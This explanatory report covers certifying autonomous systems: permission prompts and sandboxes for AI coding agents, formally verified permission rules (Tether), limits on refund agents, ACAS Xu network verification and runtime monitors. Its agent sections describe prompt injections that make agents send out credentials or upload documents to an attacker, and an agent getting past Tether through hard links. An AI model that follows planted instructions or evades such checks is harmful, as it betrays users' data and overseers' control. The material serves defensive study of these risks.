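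The code of EROS could still differ from the model, so a kernel bug could let a confined program out. Shapiro notes in his slides that the verification covered the confinement mechanism but not its implementation, and never would. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved limits on what a program can write and how its authority can grow under seL4, a later capability kernel. Their proofs are machine-checked and extend to the kernel's actual code.

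The EROS model also leaves out covert channels, which are ways of signalling that use no capability. A confined program could keep the processor busy for a second to signal a 1 and stay idle for a second to signal a 0, and another program could read the message by timing its own work. Finally, the constructor's test shows only whether the program is confined when it starts. If the buyer later gives the tax program a capability for the network, the program can send the accounts out.

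### Permission prompts and sandboxes

AI coding agents at first had wide access, and a person reviewed their actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's own computer. At launch, it could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

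A high approval rate could mean only that most proposed actions are harmless, so an experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose in a practice environment, and developers may take more care with their own code. But the decline suggests that repetition weakens per-action review, because someone who has approved fifty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless.

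Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Users probably reject many plans because they dislike the design, not because they see a danger. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that people examine one large decision more closely than many small ones.

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, within which an agent can act without asking, so fewer actions need a decision. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one that lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any secret it can read, and one that can change any file could tamper with the system to regain network access.

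In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Suppose every action would otherwise require a prompt, each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and the sandbox takes half an hour to set up (invented figures). The sandbox then saves an average of 8.4 seconds per action and makes up for its setup time after about 214 actions. Anthropic notes that developers must configure the sandbox for each new capability, so some of the setup time recurs. Users may also give more attention to the prompts that remain, since with the sandbox they see the fiftieth prompt after about 310 actions instead of 50.

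A sandbox can also stop harm that a reviewer would not recognise. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic reports that the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions would find no mismatch, because the user's prompt included the instruction to send the credentials. A sandbox that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach would still prevent the theft.

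A boundary can allow more than it appears to, however. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outsider discovered that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use an attacker's account key to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter checked only the destination, while the permission to upload came from the attacker's key, a separation that violates Hardy's maxim. The repaired filter allows a request only if it carries the token issued to that sandbox. Anthropic now recommends treating approval of a domain as granting access to every function available there.

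### Proofs about permission rules

A simple boundary can't express a rule such as "the agent may read the inventory but not send it anywhere", because such rules depend on the agent's earlier actions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that may select an unreviewed version of some software and may direct customers to the selected version, but may not do both until someone has recorded a review. A list of allowed actions that doesn't track earlier ones must treat the second step the same way whether or not the review took place.

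*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) supplies the memory by labeling data. It runs each proposed command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the permission rules allow these actions, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

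Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory into the report's file, then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the copy but labels the report as sensitive, so it blocks the second upload.

Permission rules can contain loopholes, especially when there are 24 of them, as in Tether's experiments. Sistla and colleagues therefore proved in Lean, the proof assistant also used for Keel, that their rules preserve seven invariants over sequences of actions of any length. One invariant is that an agent that starts without secret data never takes any in. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let T be the highest label on any data that the agent has taken in so far. The core of the proof is an induction on the number of actions:

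1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
2. Only two kinds of action change T, namely reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Each replaces T with max(T, ℓ), where ℓ is the label of the source.
3. The rules allow these actions only if ℓ is at most Sensitive, so max(T, ℓ) is at most Sensitive too.
4. A refused action leaves T unchanged.

Every step preserves the limit, so it holds however many actions the agent takes. Proving the full theorem also requires showing that labels follow secret data from file to file, since otherwise the agent could read a mislabelled copy.

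This proof does not depend on the agent's policy. Sistla and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the language model completely, so the certificate stays valid when the model changes, and only a change to the rules requires a new proof. Applying the rules to an action takes a few comparisons of labels, and no person or language model has to judge it. Observing the action takes longer. The tool that traced system calls slowed the experiments noticeably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest a faster one based on eBPF.

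In tests on recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. On the same sessions, the language-model classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode stopped 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless sessions. The comparison favours Tether somewhat, because its developers had refined the rules on sessions from the benchmarks and counted only sessions whose actions Tether can model. Rules about the flow of data can't judge content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit, and a monitor would have to do so in 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

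The proof also covers only abstract actions, so its guarantee depends on translating real commands into them correctly. An agent instructed to get past an early version of Tether succeeded in 40% of its attacks, in part because Tether's checks missed hard links, which give one file several names. None of the successful attacks contradicted the theorem, and the success rate fell to zero by the third version as Sistla and colleagues fixed the gaps they found.

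*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) takes its name from Necula and Lee's method but certifies single actions. For each important action, the system decides whether it is admissible, opens a record, notes what the agent assumed, waits for approval if necessary and records the outcome. "Proof" here means evidence that an auditor can replay, not a mathematical proof. Each such action needs its own record, so the method never reaches a point where it takes less work than judging every action. However, the records show who authorised an action and on what grounds, which Tether's theorem can't do. They also show whether an approval could have stopped the action or merely accompanied it.

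### The worst that a refund agent can do

In Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box*, the limits on an agent sit outside it, in a gateway that every use of a tool must pass through. One of his examples is a rule that a refund can't exceed the purchase price and that each order can have only one refund. If a shop has n orders with prices p₁ to pₙ, the total loss L then satisfies

L ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

For 10,000 orders of $50, the worst total loss is 10,000 × $50 = $500,000.

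This limit holds even if an attacker controls the agent. A certificate based on tests gives a lower estimate of the loss, but holds under narrower conditions. Suppose customers request a refund on all 10,000 orders, and tests show that the agent wrongly pays 0.3% of requests. The expected loss is 30 refunds, or $1,500. If the requests in use differ from the certified distribution by a total variation distance of 5%, the bound on the error rate rises to 5.3%, for an expected loss of up to $26,500. An attacker who finds a wording that always works, and uses it in every request, can push the distance close to 1, which makes the certificate worthless but leaves the $500,000 limit in place.

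But $500,000 is also everything the shop took in. The rules allow each refund individually, so the agent could refund every order, including those of customers who never asked. A cap of $2,000 a day on total refunds would give the shop time to notice, but the gateway would have to keep a running total. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli et al., 2026) lists limits on totals across many actions among the main unresolved gaps in controlling agents.

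Enforcing the limit of one refund per order also requires a record of past refunds. Brooker's sample rule, which he offers to illustrate the rule language, checks only who is asking and whether the amount is below $500. It doesn't implement the limits he describes in words. If it were the only safeguard, an agent could refund the same $50 order repeatedly, for almost $500 each time.

### Adding or changing a tool

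Suppose the shop gives the agent a second tool, which issues goodwill credits of up to $20, once per order. The worst total loss rises from $500,000 to $700,000, even though the agent's model, its instructions and the refund rules have not changed. If the new tool had no limit per order, the loss would have no limit either. Adding the tool is like giving the tax program a network capability after the test, as its buyer did.

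Rewording a tool's description can have a similar effect because, as Surapani and colleagues explain, agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. Suppose a tool can edit any field of an order, but its description mentions only delivery addresses. In tests, the agent uses the tool only for addresses, and the examiner certifies the agent on that basis. The tool's supplier then rewrites the description to say that the tool corrects any detail of an order. The tool's code and the agent are unchanged, and the permission rules still list the tool under the same name. But the agent may now change a price from $50 to $5,000 and then refund $5,000. The rules allow both steps, so the envelope now includes price changes that nobody has examined.

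An examiner would have found this danger at the start by working out the worst case from the tool's code, but would have missed it by relying on the description or on tests of the agent. The gateway can remove the danger by taking the purchase price from the payment record, which the agent can't edit.

Tools that run on another company's servers are harder to control than locally installed ones. A user can inspect a local tool and keep it at one version, but Anthropic warns that a remote tool can start to behave differently at any time after the user has approved it. A fingerprint of the tool's definition would reveal a change to its description, but not a change to the code if the description stayed the same. The shop can still limit the damage, for example by capping how much its payment account sends out each day.

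## A verified neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

A cap on refunds protects a shop because the shop can survive the worst outcome the cap allows, but no such cap can protect an aircraft from bad collision-avoidance advice. The system has only five possible outputs, and each, including the advice to do nothing, can be right in one encounter and fatal in another. An overseer therefore has to examine the policy itself, which in this case is a set of neural networks small enough for mathematical analysis.

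### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but recent flight management computers have 512 megabytes of memory, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, and an early prototype needed less than 3 megabytes.

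The prototype uses seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

The output is a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The designers reduced the time input to nine values and trained a separate network for each combination of time and previous advisory, for a total of 9 × 5 = 45 networks. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 internal units in six layers. Each has about 13,300 learned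 numbers, or about 600,000 across all 45.

An earlier evaluation ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, objected that simulations can't rule out faulty advice between the tested points, because the inputs vary continuously. They instead set out to prove statements about whole regions of inputs. One such statement is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast.

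### A proof for a network with two units

The internal units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Tests can't prove this because they cover only some of the infinitely many values of x. A quick calculation with ranges can't prove it either. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation shows only that their sum is at most 2. It ignores the fact that the two units can't both be large at once. The same weakness makes the eBPF verifier reject safe programs.

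Splitting the problem into cases removes the weakness. Each ReLU is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving 0. In each case, the settings of both ReLUs are fixed, so the network is a linear formula.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x = 0 | x + (−x) | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| off | on | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | −x | 1 |
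| off | off | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input, and y is at most 1 in all of them, so the property holds. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.8, the second case would have contained a counterexample, such as x = 0.9. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10^90, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

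### Reluplex and the ten properties

Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of the cases by postponing the split. It builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Reluplex treats the sum entering a ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, and temporarily allows pairs of values that the ReLU could not produce.

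Suppose the question is whether the small network can produce an output of at least 0.5 from an input between 0 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every variable to 0. The output is then too small, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5 as well.
3. The sum entering the first unit is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5. It raises that sum to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5.
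4. The sum entering the second unit becomes −0.5, so that unit correctly gives 0. Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

This search didn't require splitting any unit into its two cases. On the real networks, Reluplex splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and if this shows that a unit's sum can't be negative, the unit must be on and doesn't need splitting. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

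Reluplex tested each of ten properties by searching for an input that violated it. A property holds if no such input exists.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 false | 23 |
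| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
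| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The listed times add up to about ten days of computing. Two of the properties turned out false. Property 8 failed because of a real disagreement between the network and the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Property 2 failed because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, but the researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the specification rather than the policy.

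Reluplex's results also carry a weaker guarantee than the proofs for packet filters. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, with checks to keep the errors small, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It also didn't produce a proof that a separate checker could examine, so an overseer had to trust the whole program.

### Network verifiers in 2025 and 2026

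Verification no longer takes those ten days. Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which attracted 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It included 186 ACAS Xu problems, because the organisers now check the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems. PyRAT ran on a computer with a graphics processor, so better algorithms account for only part of the gain in speed.

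The largest network in the competition has 138 million learned numbers and classifies photographs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of this network, but each property concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so the proofs don't cover other photographs. Some much smaller networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of transformers, the type of network behind language models, although these transformers had only about 70,000 learned numbers. In another benchmark, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 learned numbers sorts them. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model.

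A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but this result deserves caution because ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks. The designers of this benchmark had removed most cases with known violations, so a wrong answer of "proved" might never be caught. A false claim of a violation is easy to expose by running the network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check, as Necula and Lee did.

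The tool Vibecheck came second, with no penalties and a score within 3% of the winner's. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. As with Keel, AI has made this kind of certification easier to develop. But Vibecheck, unlike Keel, has no proof of its own correctness, so its record in the competition is the main reason to trust it.

A designer can also require a network to match every entry in the original table, instead of satisfying ten selected properties. Christensen and colleagues did this for two simplified, related systems. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of entries. Together, the network and the stored corrections match the table exactly, and for the horizontal system they are almost a thousand times smaller than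 the table. The guarantee covers the points in the table but not the inputs between them.

### Good decisions that lead to a collision

All these results concern single decisions, but keeping two aircraft apart depends on a long sequence of decisions, each of which changes the inputs to the next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

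Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The drone also keeps a constant speed, receives perfect sensor data, and follows each advisory exactly and at once. The networks issue new advice every second, and the analysis checks for collisions only at those moments. If a system fails under these conditions, it has a serious flaw, because a slow response or a faulty sensor can't have caused the failure. A proof of safety under the same conditions would be much weaker evidence, since real intruders turn and real sensors make errors.

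Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the unsafe situations into 1,267,200 groups and calculated, for each possible advisory, where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and kept only the positions where the networks would have given that advisory. They repeated this step to trace each collision further back in time. If the trace reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an ordinary encounter can end in that collision. Finally, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. They usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute.

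In the most troubling one, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind a drone flying at 114 feet per second. If the drone had kept its heading, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart, according to a calculation from the published starting positions. But when they are 54,540 feet apart, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for the next 54 seconds, turning the drone almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

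None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, properties 5 and 6 only when the intruder is heading in almost exactly the opposite direction, and the rest only when the aircraft are at different altitudes. The networks could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still cause this collision.

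Adding more properties of the same kind would help only up to a point. During the first 35 seconds of turning, each extra second reduces the eventual passing distance by only about 50 to 150 feet, so no single advisory looks dangerous. Whether the first turn is a mistake depends on the advice that follows it. To rule out the collision, a specification must either describe the whole encounter or define a set of safe situations and require every step to stay within it, as in Jilk's definition of a certified policy.

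In another unsafe encounter, the networks switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch happens when the angle that gives the intruder's direction jumps from one end of its scale to the other. The scale runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so an intruder directly behind the drone can cause this jump while hardly moving. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the collision.

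Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions, and repeated the experiment 100 times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch had 17 unsafe encounters on average, or about one in 88,000. With the aircraft changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. In the same-altitude simulations, the intruder in every unsafe encounter flew faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

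Evaluators usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without them. A system that prevents many collisions can do well on this measure even if it causes a few others, as happened in the chase from behind.

Bak and Tran did prove safety within a narrower range of conditions. No encounter is unsafe if the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second they found a collision. The certified speeds are close to the speed of sound at sea level, about 1,116 feet per second, so few drones could use this certificate. The certificate also applies only to a modified system that rounds its inputs to the grid before running the networks. Rounding makes the advice slightly less precise, but it leaves a finite number of inputs, so the method works for a network of any size or type.

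### A monitor with a verified fallback

When nobody can verify a policy over its whole envelope, a designer can verify a simpler controller and keep it ready to take over. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller designed to handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

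The monitor has to act before the system becomes unsafe, while the fallback can still prevent harm. Let V be the set of situations from which the fallback keeps the system safe from then on. Let R(s) be the set of all situations that the system could reach from its current situation s before the next check, whatever the learned controller does. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if

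R(s) ⊆ V,

meaning that every situation in R(s) is also in V. Suppose the system starts inside V. If the condition holds, the system will still be inside V at the next check. If it fails, the monitor switches now, while the system is still inside V and the fallback still works. By induction the system stays safe for as long as it runs. As with Tether's permission rules, someone can retrain or replace the network without invalidating the certificate. What needs proof is the fallback, the monitor and the model of how the system moves.

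In the chase from behind, the fallback could be "keep the current heading", and V could contain every situation in which straight flight leaves more than 500 feet between the aircraft. To keep the arithmetic simple, the monitor here checks only the network's next advisory instead of every possible one. According to the published trace, flying straight from 20 seconds before the end would leave about 546 feet, but one more second of turning would reduce that to about 497. The monitor would therefore switch to the fallback 20 seconds before the end, and the aircraft would pass about 546 feet apart instead of 254. That is only 46 feet above the limit, which leaves little room for sensor errors or a small turn by the intruder. A monitor that required 2,000 feet would switch 18 seconds earlier.

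A wider margin also causes more needless switches, in which the monitor takes over even though the learned controller would have avoided the danger. Infrequent checks have the same effect. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stationary queue at 20 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 40 metres to stop. The learned controller might accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared before the next check. These figures are all invented. The table gives the distance from the queue at which the monitor must switch to the fallback.

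| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Braking distance at the new speed | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.0 m | 40.8 m | 42.8 m |
| 1 second | 21.0 m | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

A learned controller that brakes just as hard, starting at 60 metres, stops 20 metres short of the queue. The monitor never interferes when it checks ten times a second, but when it checks only once a second, it takes over unnecessarily on every approach.

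Needless switches matter because the fallback usually performs worse. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how the monitor can return control to the learned controller once the system is safe and stable again. Another remedy is Neural Simplex, in which the learned controller receives some information from the safe one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that this reduces unnecessary switches.

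The argument fails if the system starts outside V. In another of Bak and Tran's encounters, the intruder comes into range on a course that would bring it within about 493 feet of the drone if neither aircraft turned. Keeping the current heading is then already unsafe, so a monitor with only that fallback has nothing safe to switch to. The designer could verify a second manoeuvre, such as a turn away from the intruder's path, or give the system a longer range so that it can act sooner. A remote pilot could take over only if one were ready to respond within seconds.

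A car can often fall back on stopping, and a refund agent can stop paying, but an aeroplane has to keep flying. Bak and Tran point out that an intruder that is faster than the drone and tries to hit it can make any collision avoidance system unsafe. No fallback exists against such an intruder, so V is empty however good the controllers are. A certificate for collision avoidance therefore has to include an assumption about how the other aircraft will fly.

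## Driverless taxis in a city-wide power cut

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, but stopping can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross the dark junctions on their own and usually did, but some first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. So many requests came in at once that cars stood waiting in the road, and a few held up an ambulance and fire crews.

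### Two permits for one taxi service

California divides responsibility for approving driverless taxi services between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge for rides. Huneycutt (2026) explains this division in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, which approves an expansion of Waymo's service.

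A company applying to the DMV must state its cars' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, such as certain areas, types of road, hours and weather. This domain is the envelope of the certificate. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that its cars are unable to drive themselves outside the domain, so each car acts as its own envelope monitor. The company must also describe how the cars react if conditions change around them, for example by moving out of traffic and stopping.

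California's DMV adopted new rules in April 2026. A company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the safety case covers, including when the cars request help from remote staff and how quickly the staff respond. The company does the testing, and the DMV, which can consult outside experts, decides whether the results are good enough.

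Waymo got its permits under earlier rules, which some critics thought placed too much trust in companies. Mountain View Voice's *Waymo presses ahead on driverless testing* (2018) reported that Waymo's first permit for driverless testing matched the company's application almost word for word. John Simpson of the nonprofit Consumer Watchdog objected that Waymo could certify its cars internally, while a human driver has to pass a written exam and a road test. The DMV replied that it had reviewed the application thoroughly.

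Fifty thousand miles is modest evidence by itself. If the cars drive that far without a certain type of failure, the DMV can be 95% confident only that the failure occurs less often than about once every 16,700 miles. A fleet of 800 cars that each drive 100 miles a day (invented figures) could still have nearly five such failures a day. The test also reveals little about failures that arise when hundreds of cars need help together, because a handful of test cars could cross dark junctions all day without forming a queue.

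The permit has no expiry date. A company must apply again, and drive another 25,000 test miles, before it adds an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. It can change the policy by updating its driving software without recertification, unless the update adds functions that the company hasn't disclosed. Examining every update would delay safety repairs, which the DMV requires companies to make. But without those examinations, one permit covers a succession of policies, including some that the DMV has never examined.

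The approved operating domain can also grow quickly. A month before the blackout, the DMV extended Waymo's domain from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

The CPUC's review is narrower. It covers a passenger safety plan, which explains, for instance, how riders can reach support staff and what the company does if someone threatens a rider. The CPUC first allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in August 2023.

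If problems emerge, the DMV can suspend or revoke a permit, normally after 30 days' notice. It can also restrict what the permit allows by limiting the fleet, areas, road types or hours, or by requiring a person in each car. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

### Remote staff as a reserve

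Because nobody has to approve every turn a certified car makes, a small staff can support a large fleet. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reported that the fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout. If staffing was the same then, each assistant supported about 36 cars.

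The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car that meets an ambiguous situation sends a question, and an assistant usually answers within seconds. The car then makes its own decision and can reject the advice. This escalation is a form of per-action review, used only when a car requests it. It takes little staff time as long as requests are rare and don't all arrive at once.

### The afternoon of 20 December

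The blackout began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company. In its answers to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) stated that some traffic signals were dark by noon. For the next five hours its cars handled them without notable trouble, treating each dark junction as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Waymo did not explain the timing. Answers slowed down, and some cars waited at the junctions for them.

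Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. About ten minutes later, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all the places the mayor had reported had been clear since before 7.

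Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by these cars under the CPUC's definition, which covers cars that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

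The policy did fairly well when judged one junction at a time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop. But the long stops came close together, on streets that were already congested.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials said that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. The surge of requests also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an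 hour to respond in one case.

Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to say how long the stranded cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would increase its capacity.

### How a queue of cars forms

Staffing that is ample on ordinary days can fail in a blackout, as an example with invented numbers shows. A city has 800 driverless taxis and 10 remote assistants. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 1,200 answers an hour. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. The cars make these requests independently, so the requests are spread out. By the standard formula for such queues, all ten assistants are busy for only about one request in 400.

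Then the power fails. Each moving car now meets 20 dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at 10% of them, which raises its requests from 0.5 to 2.5 an hour. The whole fleet would send 2,000 requests an hour, more than the assistants can answer, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue stand still and send no new requests. The queue therefore stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer. Let N be the number of cars, S the number stopped, q the hourly requests from each moving car, and K the number of answers the assistants can give in an hour. Then

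q(N − S) = K, so S = N − K/q = 800 − 1,200/2.5 = 320.

Two-fifths of the fleet is now standing still, and each request takes 16 minutes (320/1,200 of an hour). Most of these cars stop early, with almost 230 standing still after the first half-hour.

| Situation | Requests per moving car per hour | Possible answers per hour | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 1,200 | about 3 | 30 seconds |
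| Blackout | 2.5 | 1,200 | 320 | 16 minutes |
| Blackout, and each answer takes a minute | 2.5 | 600 | 560 | 56 minutes |
| Blackout with 20 assistants | 2.5 | 2,400 | about 18 | about 30 seconds |
| Blackout, but cars ask at only 1% of dark signals | 0.7 | 1,200 | about 5 | 30 seconds |

Twenty assistants could handle this blackout, but on an ordinary day they would be idle five-sixths of the time. A cost-conscious company will be tempted to employ fewer, especially as it grows. The number of independent requests fluctuates proportionally less in a larger fleet, so 8,000 cars need only about 52 assistants, instead of 100, to keep waits just as rare on ordinary days. If the same blackout hits the whole larger fleet, 69% of the cars stop instead of 40%, and each request takes 53 minutes.

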